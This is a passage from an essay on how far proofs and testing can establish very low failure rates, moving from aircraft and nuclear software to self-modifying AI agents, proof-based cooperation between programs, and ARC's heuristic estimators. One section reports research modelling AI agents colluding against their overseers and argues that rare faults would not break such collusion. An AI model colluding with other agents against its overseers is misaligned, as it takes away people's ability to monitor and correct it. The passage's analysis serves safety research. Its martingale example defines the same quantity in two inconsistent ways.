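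In practice assessors do not know a and b, and their beliefs about the two may be connected. If the complex system fails a test, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and the developers of the simple system may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the probability of a fault common to both systems. With C = 10^−5, a = 10^−3 and b = 10^−2, the bound is

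C + a · b = 10^−5 + 10^−5 = 2 × 10^−5.

Lowering both a and b to 10^−4 would reduce their product to 10^−8, but the total would still be just over 10^−5. British guidance for civil nuclear systems advises assessors never to claim less than 10^−5 for common-cause faults.

Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found a way to avoid assuming how the beliefs are connected. If assessors are 95% confident that *a* is below 10^−4 and 90% confident that *b* is, they can be at least 85% confident that the product is below 10^−8. But this leaves up to a 15% chance that the claim is wrong, and the calculation doesn't limit the failure rate in that case.

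A valid proof is evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong. In 1997 a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 worked exactly as specified, yet it triggered a reset that blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to regain control of the stalled aircraft. The monitor treated any reported roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

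### What testing can show

Engineers can also estimate a failure rate without any proof, by running the system and counting failures. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, independently. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any higher, n successes in a row would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is at most about 0.001. To claim 10^−9 they would need three billion trials, all of them successful and all representative of real use.

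For aircraft software, that takes far too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a failure probability of 10^−9 per ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

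Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the process enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to become reliable enough for the flight, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

The obstacle is the number of inputs, since flight software may process ten or more every second. By the same calculation, a system that handles one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second.

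Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They start with an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate and then sees the system run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for some time without a failure, its chance of surviving another period of the same length is only one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of surviving another million hours is about 0.1%. An observer can be much more confident only by starting with strong reasons to trust the system.

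A proof can supply such reasons, and tests then become much more informative. Suppose that a system never fails if the argument for it is sound, and that the argument has a 10^−4 chance of being flawed. If a flawed system fails with probability p on each use, the probability that it passes n tests and then fails on the next use is p(1 − p)^n. This is largest when p = 1/(n + 1), and it is always below 0.37/n. After n successful tests, the probability of a failure on the next use is therefore at most about

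10^−4 × 0.37/n.

For n = 10,000 this is 3.7 × 10^−9, without any assumption about how bad a flawed system would be. The same tests without the proof support only a bound of 3 × 10^−4. But the first figure is only as reliable as the 10^−4 used to calculate it.

In their twenty-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini add that faster computers have made very large simulated test campaigns feasible. The main doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that judges the results is correct.

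### Where the probability of a flaw comes from

Ideally, engineers would look up how often proofs about similar systems have turned out to be wrong, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects this information. The checker bugs of 2026 show that the rate is not zero. However, people found them by searching for bugs, so they do not show how often ordinary proofs are affected.

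Even good records would take a long time to support a low figure. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and one starts with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Getting the chance of a flaw down to 10^−4 this way would take about 10,000 earlier projects without a flaw.

Published research offers more data, though about a different kind of argument. Ord and colleagues cite a study of a medical database which found that about six in every 100,000 papers had been retracted. The study estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious errors do not always lead to retraction, so even the higher estimate may understate how many papers contain them.

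The evidence about errors in mathematics is mostly anecdotal, as the essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* admits of its own examples. Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most new results were true but that perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a German collected edition, and she could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. Other mathematicians guess that anywhere from well below 1% to a third of papers are seriously flawed.

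If Boas was right, P(unsound) is very high for published proofs, but a theorem is seldom false just because its published proof is flawed. It would be risky to assume the same about software. Mathematicians seem to have a good sense of which statements are true before they can prove them, and the essay quotes Anders Sandberg's suspicion that this sense does not carry over to other fields. Littlewood and Strigini likewise warned in 1993 that if a proof about a program is wrong, the program's failure rate could be anywhere from very low to very high.

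The best recent evidence concerns misstated theorems. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 papers from this leading journal into Lean by hand. They reviewed every statement, then used AI models to look for mistakes. Seven of the papers left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the printed theorem was false. For example, one theorem gives an upper limit proportional to the logarithm of a number ℓ. When ℓ is 1, the logarithm is zero and so is the limit, but the quantity it applies to is positive.

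For another 11 papers, the mistake was in the team's own Lean statement. That is 22% of the statements, even though specialists wrote and reviewed them and were trying to be faithful to the source. The team corrected them all before release, and nobody has reported another mistake since. Even if all 50 are now right, by the 3/n rule the error rate could still be as high as 6% for statements that go through the same process. The papers are not a random sample, because the team began with the theorems that were easiest to state. Engineers' specifications may be simpler than research mathematics, but there is usually no published theorem to compare them with.

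The error rate of human-written proofs may also be a poor guide to the reliability of proofs written by AI. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines a system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. That error rate might be lower than the published literature's, but readers have learned which human-written papers to trust, and they would have no such experience with the system's papers.

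### Judgements that look like measurements

The 10^−4 in the worked example is therefore an assumption, as is the 10^−2. Critics object that such numbers are judgements presented as measurements. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from data about a program's development, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect reject probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of resources and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion".

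Some published figures deserve this criticism. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) used AI models to check tens of thousands of mathematics papers and reports error rates from 3.6% in one field to 13.6% in another. It gives these rates to a decimal place but does not report how often human experts agreed with the models. The error rate for category theory is 6.1% in some parts of the paper and 0% in others. The paper also lists seven faulty papers by Leonhard Euler, and says that for four of them the AI model's own attempt was wrong too.

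Judgements can become more like measurements if somebody checks them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI model to look for mistakes in published papers about AI. Experts examined 316 suspected mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263, more than four per paper. Most of the mistakes the model found were minor and did not affect the main conclusions, so an error rate means little unless we know which errors it includes.

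Littlewood and Rushby reply that their numbers represent what assessors believe and were never meant as measurements. Writing the numbers down lets other people challenge each one. Littlewood and Strigini add that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They consider it a benefit of the method if the calculation shows little reason for confidence in a system.

This reply works best when people use the formula to test a claim. Suppose a manufacturer says that the total failure probability is at most 2 × 10^−9, of which the proof accounts for 10^−9. If a flawed system would fail with probability 10^−2, the chance of a flaw can be at most 10^−7. The manufacturer would have to argue that at most one in ten million arguments of this quality is flawed, and no evidence about human or machine proofs comes close to supporting that. The conclusion would hold even if the 10^−2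 were off by a factor of ten in either direction.

The reply is much weaker when someone reports the formula's output, such as 1.001 × 10^−6, as the system's failure rate. Only its rough size means anything, and even that depends on two guesses. But leaving the guesses out can produce worse numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference on global catastrophes. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such a number is far greater than the number.

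Ord and colleagues also apply their formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reported risk of 10^−9 is the right figure to use, and a 10% chance that the right figure is 10^−6. The weighted average is still about 10^−7, a hundred times the reported risk.

### Improvement without a guarantee

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how to make advanced AI safe, published *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. The paper argues that nobody can be completely certain that a specification covers everything people care about, or that a complex proof contains no error. Proofs can still give people more confidence in a system.

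MIRI's examples come from cryptography, where designers often advertise systems as "provably secure". In 2007 researchers published a new kind of digital signature with a proof of its security. Two years later others showed how to break it, and the four-page proof of one theorem was found to contain an error. In an earlier case, the problem was in the specification. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that breaking a certain encryption system is as hard as factoring a large number. The proof had not considered an attacker who can trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice, and Ron Rivest soon pointed out that this makes breaking the system much easier. MIRI expected the specification to be even harder to write for a "friendly" AI, one that reliably acts in people's interests, because it would involve difficult philosophy.

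A footnote quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who wrote in 2005 that if the formal system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Such a proof is very different from the 30-step argument about the collider. If every step had its own 10^−4 chance of error, ten thousand steps would contain at least one error with probability 63%. In a machine-checked proof, the same rules apply to every step, so a doubt about the rules counts only once. Yudkowsky's claim is right about the logic but not quite right about a physical checker, because a longer proof gives hardware faults more time to occur and has more chances to trigger a bug in the checker.

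MIRI summed up its message about friendly AI by saying that a system proved correct might work, while one not proved correct definitely won't. The first claim follows from the doubts about specifications and proofs, but the second is much stronger than anything the essay argues for. Without a proof, people may have little evidence that a system is safe, but that does not make the probability of failure 1.

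## Guarantees over long sequences of an agent's decisions

A nuclear plant's emergency system may have to work only a few times in its life, so if the chance of failure is small each time, it is also small overall. An AI agent, which chooses and carries out actions on its own, can make millions of decisions, and future agents may also rewrite their own code many times. Over that many steps, the overall risk depends heavily on whether each step adds a new chance of failure or all the steps rely on the same doubtful assumption.

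### How small risks add up

Suppose each step fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of at least one failure in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − exp(−np).

With p = 10^−9 and a billion steps, np is 1, and the probability of at least one failure is about 63%.

Now suppose that the steps can fail only because of a shared flaw, such as a false axiom or a bug in the checker that approved them all, and that this flaw exists with probability 10^−6. Then the probability that any step fails is at most 10^−6, however long the agent runs.

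| Number of steps | Independent failures, 10^−9 per step | One shared flaw with probability 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001% | At most 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | About 0.0001% | At most 0.0001% |
| 1 million | About 0.1% | At most 0.0001% |
| 1 billion | About 63% | At most 0.0001% |
| 10 billion | About 99.995% | At most 0.0001% |

For a single step, the shared flaw is up to a thousand times as dangerous as the independent failures, but beyond a thousand steps the independent failures are worse. Failures that occur together were the main danger for three computers with a voter. But when one failure anywhere is enough to make a whole sequence fail, it is better for failures to occur together, because then most sequences have none.

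### Agents that approve their own successors

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) used this difference to argue for something like proof in AI systems that rewrite themselves. The post introduced his draft paper with Marcello Herreshoff on tiling agents, which approve successors very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

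Some changes to an agent's code could be catastrophic, such as a change to the part that interprets its goals. If a statistical test approves each change, every approval has some chance of being wrong, and these chances add up over a billion changes. To keep the total below 1%, the chance of error in each approval would have to be below about 10^−11. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 300 billion trials without a failure.

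Yudkowsky argued that proofs "are as strong as their axioms". If the axioms are true, every theorem that follows from them is true, so the billionth proof is no more doubtful than the first. The argument applies to an agent's own code because a computer chip is a highly deterministic environment that a logical model can describe well. Yudkowsky did not claim that it applies to the world outside the chip, or that proofs would make an AI absolutely safe.

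In symbols, let a be the probability that the axioms are false or the checker is unsound, and h the probability that a given step fails for any other reason. The probability of at least one failure in n steps is then at most

a + nh.

Proofs help by making h very small. They do not make a zero, but a does not grow with n.

One participant in the discussion doubted that this was necessary, because people constantly change in small ways and mostly keep their goals. Yudkowsky answered that people do not change themselves billions of times in a row, so their stability is no evidence that human-quality reasoning would be reliable enough.

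The approach also faces the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* explains that, in one model based on formal logic, an agent cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites because it cannot prove that its own methods of proof are trustworthy.

### Hardware errors in a long run

Another participant asked why a statistical guarantee that the probability of failure is below 10^−100 would not be enough. Someone replied that even a deterministic theorem prover fails far more often than that on current hardware. This is also a problem for Yudkowsky's argument, since a new hardware error can occur at every step, however good the logic is.

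Suppose hardware errors make a computer approve a bad change with probability 10^−7 per step. Over a billion steps, it will approve about 100 bad changes. If three computers check every change and a perfect voter takes the majority answer, independent errors produce a wrong approval with probability about 3 × 10^−14 per step, or 0.003% over the whole run. But if 1% of each computer's errors affect all three at once, the probability rises to about 10^−9 per step, and the chance of at least one wrong approval over the whole run is about 63%.

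The true rate of bad approvals should be well below the rate of hardware errors. A random error in a proof checker is more likely to cause a crash or a rejection than an approval, and a wrong approval does harm only if the proposed change was bad. But an error can also corrupt the agent's code after the checker has approved it.

MIRI did not expect proofs to prevent hardware failures. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from October 2013, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI compared a safe AI with a robot bound for Mars, for which engineers prove some properties, test other parts statistically, and add redundant hardware to cope with cosmic rays. The hardware objection shows that no physical agent can have a zero independent chance of failure per step, but Yudkowsky had asked only that this chance not be significant. Whether engineers can make it small enough for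 a billion steps depends mostly on how well they can prevent a single cause from disabling several redundant parts at once.

### Lasting reliability without proofs

Other participants thought proofs were not the only way to keep the total risk small. One noted that if the chance of failure is 1% at the first step, 0.1% at the second, 0.01% at the third and so on, the total stays below 2% forever. Another asked what would make the chances fall like that.

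A graduate student in machine learning suggested using martingales, random quantities whose expected next value always equals their present value. Another participant worked out what this might mean for an AI. Let X measure how well things are going, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose the expected value of X never falls from one step to the next. Then the probability of having avoided a catastrophe is at least the starting value of X, however much time has passed. Wang and colleagues used the same reasoning for programs on unreliable hardware.

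Their random walk, in which a counter goes up by one with probability 3/4 and down by one with probability 1/4, can serve as an example if reaching 0 now counts as a catastrophe. If the counter is at x, let

X = 1 − (1/3)^x.

Suppose a counter starts at 10, and each step has a 25% chance of lowering it by 1 and a 75% chance of raising it by 1. Let X be (1/3)^n, where n is the counter's current value. The average of X after the next step is exactly its present value, so the counter has at most a (1/3)^10 chance of ever reaching 0, or one in 59,049. The counter usually recovers from setbacks before they accumulate.

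The participant who worked this out thought it mostly restated the problem, because it does not explain how to build an AI that meets the condition. Yudkowsky could not see where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from, since tests that rely on independent samples from a fixed distribution become less reliable when circumstances change. The student replied that some statistical tests do not need that assumption.

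Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, later developed a method that combines shrinking error rates with a test based on martingales. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a test that compares the new version with the old one. The k-th test may wrongly accept a change with probability at most

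δ / (k(k + 1)) = δ/k − δ/(k + 1).

When we add these limits for all k, every term cancels except the first, which is δ. So the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most δ, even over infinitely many tests, and the tests do not have to be independent.

Each test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets, on fresh examples, that the new version will score higher than the old one. The system accepts the change only if the money reaches 1/α, where α is the error allowed for that test. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

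Later tests need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. Suppose δ = 5% and a change raises the average score by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simpler version of the test, with a fixed number of examples, about 240,000 examples are enough to accept this change with 90% probability if it is the first one tested, and about 1.3 million are enough if it is the billionth. Halving the improvement quadruples the number of examples needed.

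This answers the objection that nothing would make the error rates fall, but only partly answers Yudkowsky's. The guarantee covers the average score on a chosen set of tasks, and an agent may later face different ones. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that if someone tries a policy 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the real world, the real trial does not come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Wu and colleagues also assume that the testing code works correctly and that the agent cannot rewrite it. A bug in that code is a shared flaw, like a bug in a proof checker.

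*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) derives a stricter limit for a gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe and never collects more evidence. To keep its total risk over N changes below B, the gate can accept an unsafe change with a probability of only about B/N, and it then rejects most safe changes too. Suppose the classifier's scores for safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves two standard deviations apart. With a total risk of 5% over a billion changes, the gate accepts only about four in a million safe changes. Collecting more examples at each step, as in the test of Wu and colleagues, moves the curves further apart.

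Scrivens shows that a gate can avoid this limit if it has a proved bound on how much a change can affect the system, because the gate then never accepts an unsafe change and still accepts some safe ones. But such a bound may hold only in exact arithmetic, as Murray's false certificates for neural networks showed, so it must also allow for rounding.

Yudkowsky clarified in the 2013 discussion that the eventual solution might not use theorems and might only be "logic-like", meaning that its reliability does not decline with each change. In the conversation with Open Philanthropy, he described an AI that reasons about the world with probabilities, which will sometimes mislead it, but whose method for changing itself always works. This makes the position more plausible, but it is also open to the complaint made about martingales, that it describes what the method should achieve without explaining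 how.

### Two programs that prove each other cooperative

Some decisions do not need that much reliability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, so two players who each maximize their own score get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

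In one version of the game, the players are programs that can read each other's code. One simple program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate, and no defector can exploit them, but two versions that differ by a single character both defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. It is hard to see at first how two FairBots could cooperate, since each must first prove that the other will.

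They do cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, the one behind the Löbian obstacle. It states that if a system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then it can prove φ. The argument for two FairBots runs as follows:

1. Let φ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If φ has a proof, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and therefore cooperates itself. That makes φ true.
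3. The system can prove step 2 by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove φ. Both programs find this proof, and both cooperate.

No opponent can exploit FairBot in this model, as long as the axioms prove only true statements about what programs do. Two FairBots can also cooperate even if they were written by different programmers or in different programming languages.

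This FairBot searches through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the result to programs that search only for proofs of up to k symbols. Both programs cooperate if k is large enough and defect otherwise. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists how large k must be as an open problem.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check that bounded FairBots cooperate. It also settles what happens when a bounded FairBot meets its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. FairBot cannot be the one that cooperates,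 because the other program would then be exploiting it, so FairBot defects and its mirror image gets 0 points. Cooperating only after proving that the other program will cooperate is therefore much safer than cooperating unless there is a proof that it will defect.

### When the verified partner defects anyway

The theorem about two FairBots is exact, but the computers that run them can fail. Suppose a program has correctly proved that its partner will cooperate, and the partner defects anyway with probability e because of a fault. The program then gets 3 points with probability 1 − e and 0 points with probability e, so on average it gets

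3(1 − e).

This is more than the 1 point from mutual defection as long as e is less than 2/3. The program also cannot do better by planning to defect, because its partner would then find no proof of cooperation and defect too.

Real hardware is far more reliable than this. About one in 1,000 chips silently corrupts data. Even if that corruption always made the partner defect, the average over all chips would still be 2.997 points. The same calculation covers other reasons for doubt, such as the possibility that the partner is running a different program from the one it showed.

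Duclaux and colleagues study doubts of that sort. In one version of their model, a program receives probabilities for what its partner's code might be, instead of the code itself. It cooperates if the programs that provably cooperate with it have a high enough total probability. Such a program can lose to a defector even if every proof is correct, because its actual partner may not be one of the programs in those proofs. With the payoffs above, cooperating still has a higher expected payoff than mutual defection if the partner cooperates with probability above 1/3.

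They use cooperation in this game to model AI agents colluding against the people overseeing them. If the payoffs are similar, overseers cannot expect occasional faults to end the collusion.

Playing many rounds does not change the threshold if each fault loses only the points for that round. With e = 10^−9 and a billion rounds, the partner has a 63% chance of defecting at least once, but the program loses only 3 points on average, out of 3 billion.

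### When one failure cannot be undone

Now suppose that the first defection destroys the program, which earns nothing in that round or afterwards. It survives i rounds with probability (1 − e)^i, so in N rounds it earns an average total of

3[(1 − e) + (1 − e)² + … + (1 − e)^N] ≈ 3(1 − exp(−Ne))/e.

Mutual defection earns N points, and cooperation earns more only if Ne is less than about 2.8. For a billion rounds, e must be below about 2.8 × 10^−9, whereas the earlier limit was 2/3. At e = 10^−8, cooperation earns about 300 million points on average, less than a third of what mutual defection earns. If the failure also harms other people, the acceptable e is even lower. Proving safety for only a few steps at a time, as some researchers propose for AI systems, does not remove this limit if each new proof has its own chance of error.

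*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) offers a guarantee for errors that an agent can recover from. Wu and colleagues limit the probability of accepting even one change that is not an improvement. Gao and colleagues instead limit the expected share of accepted changes that are harmful, meaning that they lower performance by more than a chosen amount. In their experiments with question answering and programming, a rule that accepted any change with a higher test score chose an inferior version about 46% of the time. Their method reduced this to about 3%, and the agents ended up with higher scores than under stricter statistical rules.

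That is a reasonable tradeoff if later changes can repair the damage. But with a limit of 5%, an agent that accepts 1,000 changes may accept 50 harmful ones on average. If any of them could permanently corrupt the agent's goals, that limit would be far too loose, and it would be more suitable to limit the probability of accepting even one such change.

Yudkowsky thought that errors in an agent's goals were especially likely to be permanent. The rest of the system can detect a fault that makes an AI believe things fall upwards, because the AI's predictions will fail. But if a fault changes a tenth of the AI's goals, nothing the AI observes will contradict the new ones. A participant in the 2013 discussion compared this to a drug that cures depression by removing all desire, including the desire to reverse the effect.

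The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt was less worried about single points of failure. In the conversation with Yudkowsky, he pointed out that hardly any decision in the brain comes from one localised source, and he doubted that one bad policy would ruin everything in a working system. Such redundancy can make some otherwise fatal errors recoverable, as long as the parts do not share the flaw. People outside the agent can also often restore an earlier version of it, as Wu and colleagues note. But somebody has to notice the change first, and restoring the agent does not undo what it has already done.

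## Estimates where a full proof is out of reach

An agent that makes a billion decisions may need a failure rate below one in a billion. Establishing that rate by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure, and robustness certificates for neural networks cover only small changes to particular inputs. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker results that are easier to obtain. Some are exact theorems about approximate answers. Others are estimates with no proved limit on their error, which might one day work for systems too large for any known proof.

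### A theorem about an approximate count

Many questions about risk are counting problems. Suppose a power grid has 100 components, each either working or broken, and a logical formula describes the combinations that cause a blackout. If all combinations are equally likely, the probability of a blackout is the number that make the formula true, divided by 2^100. Nobody can check 2^100 combinations one by one, and no known method can quickly count those that make the formula true for every possible formula.

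ApproxMC is a program that estimates such counts. (Logicians call each combination that makes a formula true a "model", so ApproxMC is an approximate model counter. These models are solutions of a formula, not descriptions of a machine.) It works as follows:

1. Pick a random set of the formula's variables, and flip a coin to decide whether an even or an odd number of them must be true. On average, half of the solutions meet this extra condition.
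2. Add more such conditions until the number of remaining solutions falls below a fixed limit, and list the solutions that remain.
3. If c solutions remain after m conditions, estimate the total as c · 2^m.
4. Repeat all this several times with new random conditions, and report the median.

*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small formula with exactly 180 solutions and a limit of 73. Two conditions leave 45 solutions on average. If they leave 46 in one round, the estimate is 4 × 46 = 184, as in the example.

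Tan and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove how accurate this method is. If N is the true number of solutions and c is now the reported count, then

P(N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)N) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the user chooses ε and δ. With the usual settings, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the reported count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true one with probability at least 80%. For 180 solutions, this means a count between 100 and 324.

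Repetition makes the 80% possible. A single round gives an estimate outside the allowed range with probability at most 36%. The median of nine rounds can be outside the range only if at least five of the rounds are, which has a probability of at most about 19%.

The theorem is about the method, but ApproxMC, the program people run, is heavily optimised and unverified. Tan and colleagues built a verified checker that examines each run, much as seL4's engineers check the output of their compiler. ApproxMC and the checker receive the same random bits, and ApproxMC outputs the solutions it found as a certificate. The checker confirms that these solutions are real, that their number fell below the limit only with the last condition, and that the final list is complete. The completeness check relies on a separate program outside Isabelle, so the guarantee assumes that this program is correct. It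 also assumes that the random bits are fair.

The checker fully confirmed 1,018 of 1,202 certificates (84.7%) and ran out of time or memory on the rest. The project also uncovered a bug in the solver that ApproxMC uses and a slight bias in its random bits. The published proof of the method was also missing a condition, that ε must be at most 1.

Under the theorem, the probability that a run ends with the checker accepting a wrong count is at most 20%, but more than 20% of accepted counts could be wrong. A malicious counter could submit a valid certificate only when the random bits produced a wrong count, and an invalid one otherwise. A user who tried again after each rejection would then eventually accept a wrong count. If the counter always submits valid certificates, the count is right with probability at least 80%.

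### Proofs built from an understanding of the network

ApproxMC's theorem covers every formula because people designed the method and could analyse it. A neural network's weights come from training rather than design, so a short proof about a network requires someone to work out how it operates.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a task much like that of the program that returns the larger of two numbers. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

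Each proof establishes a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The first part is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy, whatever the network's weights. The second part is the record of that calculation for one network. This record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measured the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

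The simplest proof runs the network on every input. To find shorter proofs, the researchers examined the weights and worked out the network's method. The network divides its attention among the four numbers, and each number gets about 3.4 times as much as a number one smaller. The network then copies the numbers it attends to into its output, so it usually outputs the largest.

They used this structure to prove that many inputs do not need a separate check. The network is right on four different numbers if it is right on simpler inputs that keep the largest number and the last one, and use only one of the others. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simplified versions and assume the worst case for whatever the simplification leaves out.

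| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy, average over 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Simplify the network as well | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | About 2 million | 34.9% |

All four bounds are valid, and the networks are equally accurate in each case. The shorter proofs give lower figures because they assume worst cases that never occur together. Suppose a network's score is the sum of y and z − y, where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between 0 and 0.1. The lowest values of the two parts are 0 and −10, which add up to −10. But y cannot be 0 and 10 at once, and the sum always equals z, so it is never below 0. The better proofs move the part that depends on y into the first term before computing the worst cases, which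 raises the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

This only works for connections somebody has noticed. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights, and the combined table follows a simple pattern with only a small leftover. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately and assumed the leftovers combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting accuracy bound useless.

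For example, if 10,000 errors of 0.001 all point in the same direction, they add up to 10. If their directions are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. A proof has to allow for 10 unless it includes a reason why the errors cannot all point in the same direction. Boldo and colleagues found such a reason for the rounding errors in their wave program. Gross and colleagues suspect that for neural networks there is often no short reason.

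The link between understanding and tight bounds is also useful for testing explanations of networks. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for networks that followed the simple pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general test of whether an explanation is accurate and simple, and cites further work on the method by Jaburi and colleagues (2025). But the networks in the original experiments had a single layer and lacked standard components of language models. Errors are likely to accumulate more in deeper networks, which have more places for them to combine. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens.

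### Independent until shown otherwise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has been developing such arguments since at least 2022. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether this kind of reasoning could have precise rules, as proofs do, and found no existing framework for it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) states their starting principle, that two expressions should be "presumed independent, unless there is an argument to the contrary".

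Suppose someone draws three numbers x, y and z at random between 0 and 1 and wants to know how likely it is that x > y and y > z. Each comparison holds with probability 1/2, so presuming independence gives an estimate of 1/4. But y appears in both comparisons, and a large y makes the second more likely and the first less likely. For a given y, the first comparison holds with probability 1 − y and the second with probability y. The average of their product is

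average of y(1 − y) = 1/4 − variance of y = 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6.

Noticing the shared number corrects the estimate from 1/4 to 1/6, which is exact in this case because three numbers have six equally likely orders and only one of them is right. The same presumption can cause much larger errors in longer calculations. For example, it gives a probability of 1 in 512 that ten random numbers are in descending order, when the true probability is 1 in 3,628,800.

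ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why this approach is attractive for AI safety. A program might label an AI's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating this by running the AI on random inputs would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take only about three million in total.

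ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has an estimator of this kind that is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The estimator needs a suitable explanation of the network's structure, which may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. To prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the estimator to be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

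The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes this requirement as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a network returned 1 on a hundred inputs, and nothing in its structure explained why, a mechanistic estimator would not use those results to estimate its outputs on other inputs.

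### Results for random and trained networks

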